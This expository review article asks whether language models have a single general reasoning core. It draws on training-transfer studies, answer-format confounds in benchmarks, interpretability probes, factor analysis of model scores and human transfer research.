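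Training experiments are hard to interpret because a model's score in an untrained subject can rise for reasons unrelated to a reasoning core. The trained and untrained subjects may share content. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) notes that science questions often require manipulating equations and converting units, which a model could learn from mathematics problems. Training may also teach a model to put its answer where the grading program looks for it, or to make better use of knowledge it already had.

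Much of a model's improvement on a benchmark can come from learning the answer format. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model learned to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, and its score on MATH-500, a set of ordinary competition problems, rose from 13% to 65%. The starting score was low largely because the model ignored the required format. Imitating worked examples fixed this and raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning added the last ten points.

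### Mathematics training and other abilities

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 models with reasoning training and found that many that were good at mathematics had not improved in other domains. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains more consistently than models trained by imitation. Since these models also differed in other ways, the researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One imitated a larger model's correct solutions, and the other received a reward whenever its own answer was right.

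| Average of four tests | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Much of the improvement in other reasoning comes from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to over 65 in both versions. The test uses yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so the original score is worse than guessing and probably means the original model often gave no usable answer. On the remaining three tests, the average rose from 36.6 to 37.5 with imitation and to 46.2 with reinforcement learning. Science and programming, which both overlap with mathematics, account for nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning. Scores on medical questions rose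 by less than three points.

Reinforcement learning also changed the model less. When asked for an email resigning from a job, the imitation-trained version made 158 word choices that the original model would have ranked differently, including "wait" and "hmm," while the version trained with reinforcement learning made 14. Some of the advantage of reinforcement learning therefore comes from preserving abilities the model already had, rather than from carrying mathematical reasoning into new subjects.

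### Subjects that gain from others and subjects that do not

Transfer can also run in only one direction. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called GURU that covers mathematics, programming, science, logic, tables, and simulation (predicting what code does without running it). For each domain, they trained a separate copy of a model on 3,000 problems, then tested every copy on all six domains.

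Models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other domains, but their performance on logic, simulation and tables mostly improved only after training on problems from the same domain. A single core would not explain this asymmetry, because if training on logic puzzles strengthens a core that mathematics also uses, training on mathematics should improve performance on logic puzzles too.

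Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from pretraining. The model's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning in almost any domain could bring out skills it already had in those subjects. The data included far fewer logic puzzles, so the model had to learn new skills for them. Training on other domains also raised scores much more on easy mathematics and programming tests than on hard ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

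To guard against format effects, the researchers continued training until scores stopped rising, used the same instructions throughout, and repeated the experiment with a larger model that followed instructions better. These checks make it unlikely that format explains the differences between domains. But they measured every gain against the untrained model, so the gains still include whatever the model learned about answering properly.

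They also compared a model trained on all of GURU with models that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics. One test used zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given clues such as "the baker lives next to the red house." The GURU model with 7 billion parameters scored 39.4 out of 100, and two mathematics models of the same size scored 1.0 and 0.6. The test gives partial credit, so scores this close to zero suggest that the mathematics models also had trouble with the answer format.

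Even within mathematics, more specialized training can reduce transfer. Training on harder problems raised a model's score on a difficult competition from 15.8 to 21.7, but the model scored 73.1 on a basic programming test, compared with 82.3 after training on a mix of easy and hard problems.

Two studies found that training in other domains can improve a model's mathematics. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training a model on any of four domains improved its mathematics, while its performance on logic and on puzzles improved mainly with training on that same domain. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on puzzles alone and tested it on very hard mathematics. With 32 attempts per problem, training the model to imitate puzzle solutions raised its score by 7 percentage points, and ordinary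 reinforcement learning added 6 more. Their full method, which includes a further change, raised what they call the model's capability ceiling from 16% to 36%.

The gain over many attempts shows that the puzzles did more than make the model consistent. Maniparambil and colleagues sorted its reasoning steps into nine types and found that reinforcement learning had joined calculating and checking into longer chains. This habit could work in any domain, but the model had already gone through pretraining and some fine-tuning, so it could apply the habit to mathematics it already knew.

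### Office politics and graduate science

*D-CoT* (Ubukata, 2026) makes the most thorough attempt to exclude content shared between training and tests. The training material covered seven practical fields, including office politics, supply chains and crises at public events, while the tests covered academic subjects. Qwen3-8B learned from 5,079 pairs of answers, each with one better and one worse. The better answers used tags to separate establishing facts, exploring possibilities and calculating. Ubukata removed 102 examples that resembled questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and found none that resembled the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

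The GPQA score rose from 43.0% to 52.9%. But 31% of the original model's responses contained no answer that the grading program could read, compared with under 4% after training. Ubukata therefore recalculated the scores, giving each unreadable response 25% credit, the expected result of guessing among four options. The original model's score becomes

43.0 + 0.25 × 30.9 = 50.8

and the reported gain shrinks to 3.7 points. Applying the same rule to the published figures for the trained model gives a gain of only about 3 points, or six questions out of 198.

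The average response length also fell from 5,875 tokens to 2,153, so the model seems mostly to have learned to finish its responses. That is useful in any subject, but it is a much smaller skill than reasoning. The score on MMLU-Pro rose by 9.1 points. Ubukata reports no such correction for that test, even though responses were limited to 2,048 tokens and the original model's averaged 1,742.

D-CoT rules out shared content better than it rules out format effects. Either could explain the Qwen-AgentWorld result. Yuan and colleagues' transfer from string functions to number puzzles is stronger evidence that reasoning carries over, since the two tasks share almost no content.

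### The same components in different subjects

If one core does the reasoning in every subject, researchers should be able to find its parts while a model works on one subject and, by altering them, change the model's performance on another. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, tried this with a small model specialized in mathematics. Their method works back from whether the final answer is right, through the chain of thought, to estimate how much each internal component contributed. They then amplified the components with the highest estimates.

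| Where they located the components | Where they tested them | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | School mathematics | 82.4% | 84.1% |
| Competition mathematics | Programming | 11.6% | 21.3% |
| Programming | Common sense | 21.1% | 22.7% |

The programming score nearly doubled, which is striking. The common-sense result is weak because each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%. The components also came from programming, so this result doesn't show that mathematical components help with common sense.

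Li and colleagues also compared the components they selected on different datasets. The selections for school mathematics and graduate science shared about half their components, whereas random selections overlapped by 8–14%. Switching off the top-ranked features (patterns of activation) cut the model's score on competition mathematics from 63% to 29% but hardly affected its ability to follow everyday instructions. These features do different jobs. One is active during arithmetic, another when the model begins a plan, and another when it summarizes. The findings are therefore consistent with either a set of shared tools or a single procedure with several parts.

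*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) looks for something shared across 25 tasks in two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers copied activations from one point in a chain of thought into a second run on the same question, where the model had to answer immediately. Some of these activations led the second run to the right answer, but most did not. For each task, they trained a probe to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on the other 24 tasks.

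That makes 600 pairs of tasks, and in both models the probe did better than chance on 587 of them. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful activation above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so random guessing would score 0.5. In Llama, the average was 0.84 on a probe's own task, 0.71 on other tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 on tasks of a different type. Transfer between arithmetic and the other types was weakest, at 0.55–0.63. Only the arithmetic tasks had numerical answers, so part of this gap may come from the form of the answer.

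The shared signal is therefore real but fairly weak, and it may indicate only that the model has worked out an answer. Another experiment by Mehrafarin and Konstas supports this reading. For each question, they combined the successful and unsuccessful activations into a direction that pointed towards success. Turning the model's activations in that direction raised Llama's accuracy without a chain of thought from 46% to 85%. They needed the correct answers to sort the activations, so this method can't yet be used on new questions. When they averaged the directions for a whole task, accuracy stayed at 46%, which suggests that what the questions share helps a probe recognize a useful state but doesn't help the model answer them.

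*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a benchmark that asks models to write, check and repair proofs in a very simple logical language. Models often wrote proof steps that they rejected as invalid when shown the same steps alone. If they used one procedure to judge inferences in both settings, their verdicts should agree. The demands of a long proof might explain some of the inconsistency, but it is easier to understand if writing and checking proofs rely on partly separate skills.

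### The general factor

Psychologists have asked for over a century whether one ability explains people's scores on many different tests. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explains this correlation. Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of hidden variables that could account for such correlations.

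Suppose researchers give four tests to many language models and find these correlations:

| | Programming | Logic | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Programming | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Logic | | | 0.42 |

One factor can explain the whole table. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor: 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for programming, 0.7 for logic and 0.6 for reading. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so for mathematics and programming it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

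Real language models show a similar pattern. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, on which larger models tended to score higher. Epoch AI later found that a single component accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across a newer set of benchmarks.

The pattern has large exceptions. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on a well-known mathematics competition but was consistently in the bottom half of 24 models on ProofGrid, which requires almost no knowledge of mathematics. OpenAI's 99.5% figure was for a version that could run code. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 87.6% and 91.5% on MATH-500, but they scored 35%, 49% and 94% respectively on one of the proof-writing tasks. VibeThinker-3B's scores in mathematics and science were similarly uneven.

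### A general factor without a general ability

Even a perfect general factor would not prove that a single mechanism exists. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could come from a large number of small, independent abilities, provided that each test uses many of them. If one test uses a share p₁ of the abilities and another uses a share p₂, both chosen at random, the expected correlation is

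r = √(p₁ × p₂)

Suppose there are 100 small abilities. Mathematics uses 81 of them, programming 64, logic 49 and reading 36. Mathematics and programming share about 52 abilities, and their expected correlation is √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. The expected correlations for the other pairs also match the table above exactly. Factor analysis would find the same strong factor, although none of the 100 abilities is general. This result fits a language model that is a large collection of templates or heuristics at least as well as it fits one with a core.

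Training compute can also produce a general factor, because developers usually train larger models on more text about every subject. Suppose small models score 20 or 30 in mathematics and 20 or 30 in history, with all four combinations equally common. Large models score 70 or 80 in each, again with all four combinations equally common. The two scores are uncorrelated among models of the same size, but their correlation across all the models is 0.96. A more informative analysis would compare models trained with similar amounts of compute and data.

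### Transfer and shared brain regions in people

People who score well on one kind of reasoning test tend to score well on others, but training in one area does little for distant ones. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess, music and working-memory training and found that practice improved the trained skill and sometimes very similar ones. Effects on distant skills, such as that of chess lessons on mathematics, were small and largely disappeared in studies that gave the comparison group another activity.

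Human brains use some of the same parts for many kinds of problem. The neuroscientist John Duncan and his colleagues have described a "multiple-demand" network of regions, mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes, that becomes more active as tasks get harder. Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher (2013) found overlapping activity in the same individuals across seven tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations. Damage to this network tends to lower scores on tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

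This is some of the best evidence for a shared component in any reasoner. But brain scans combine the activity of many neurons and can't show whether those neurons follow the same procedure each time. The network may mainly hold goals in mind and direct attention, while other regions supply the methods for each task.

The human evidence also shows that weak transfer doesn't rule out a shared component. An adult's multiple-demand network has had decades of use, so chess practice may add knowledge of chess without improving the network much. Similarly, pretraining could already have built a core in a language model that fine-tuning in one subject improves only a little. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their networks the exercises before any other training, but they used small networks and tested only mathematics.
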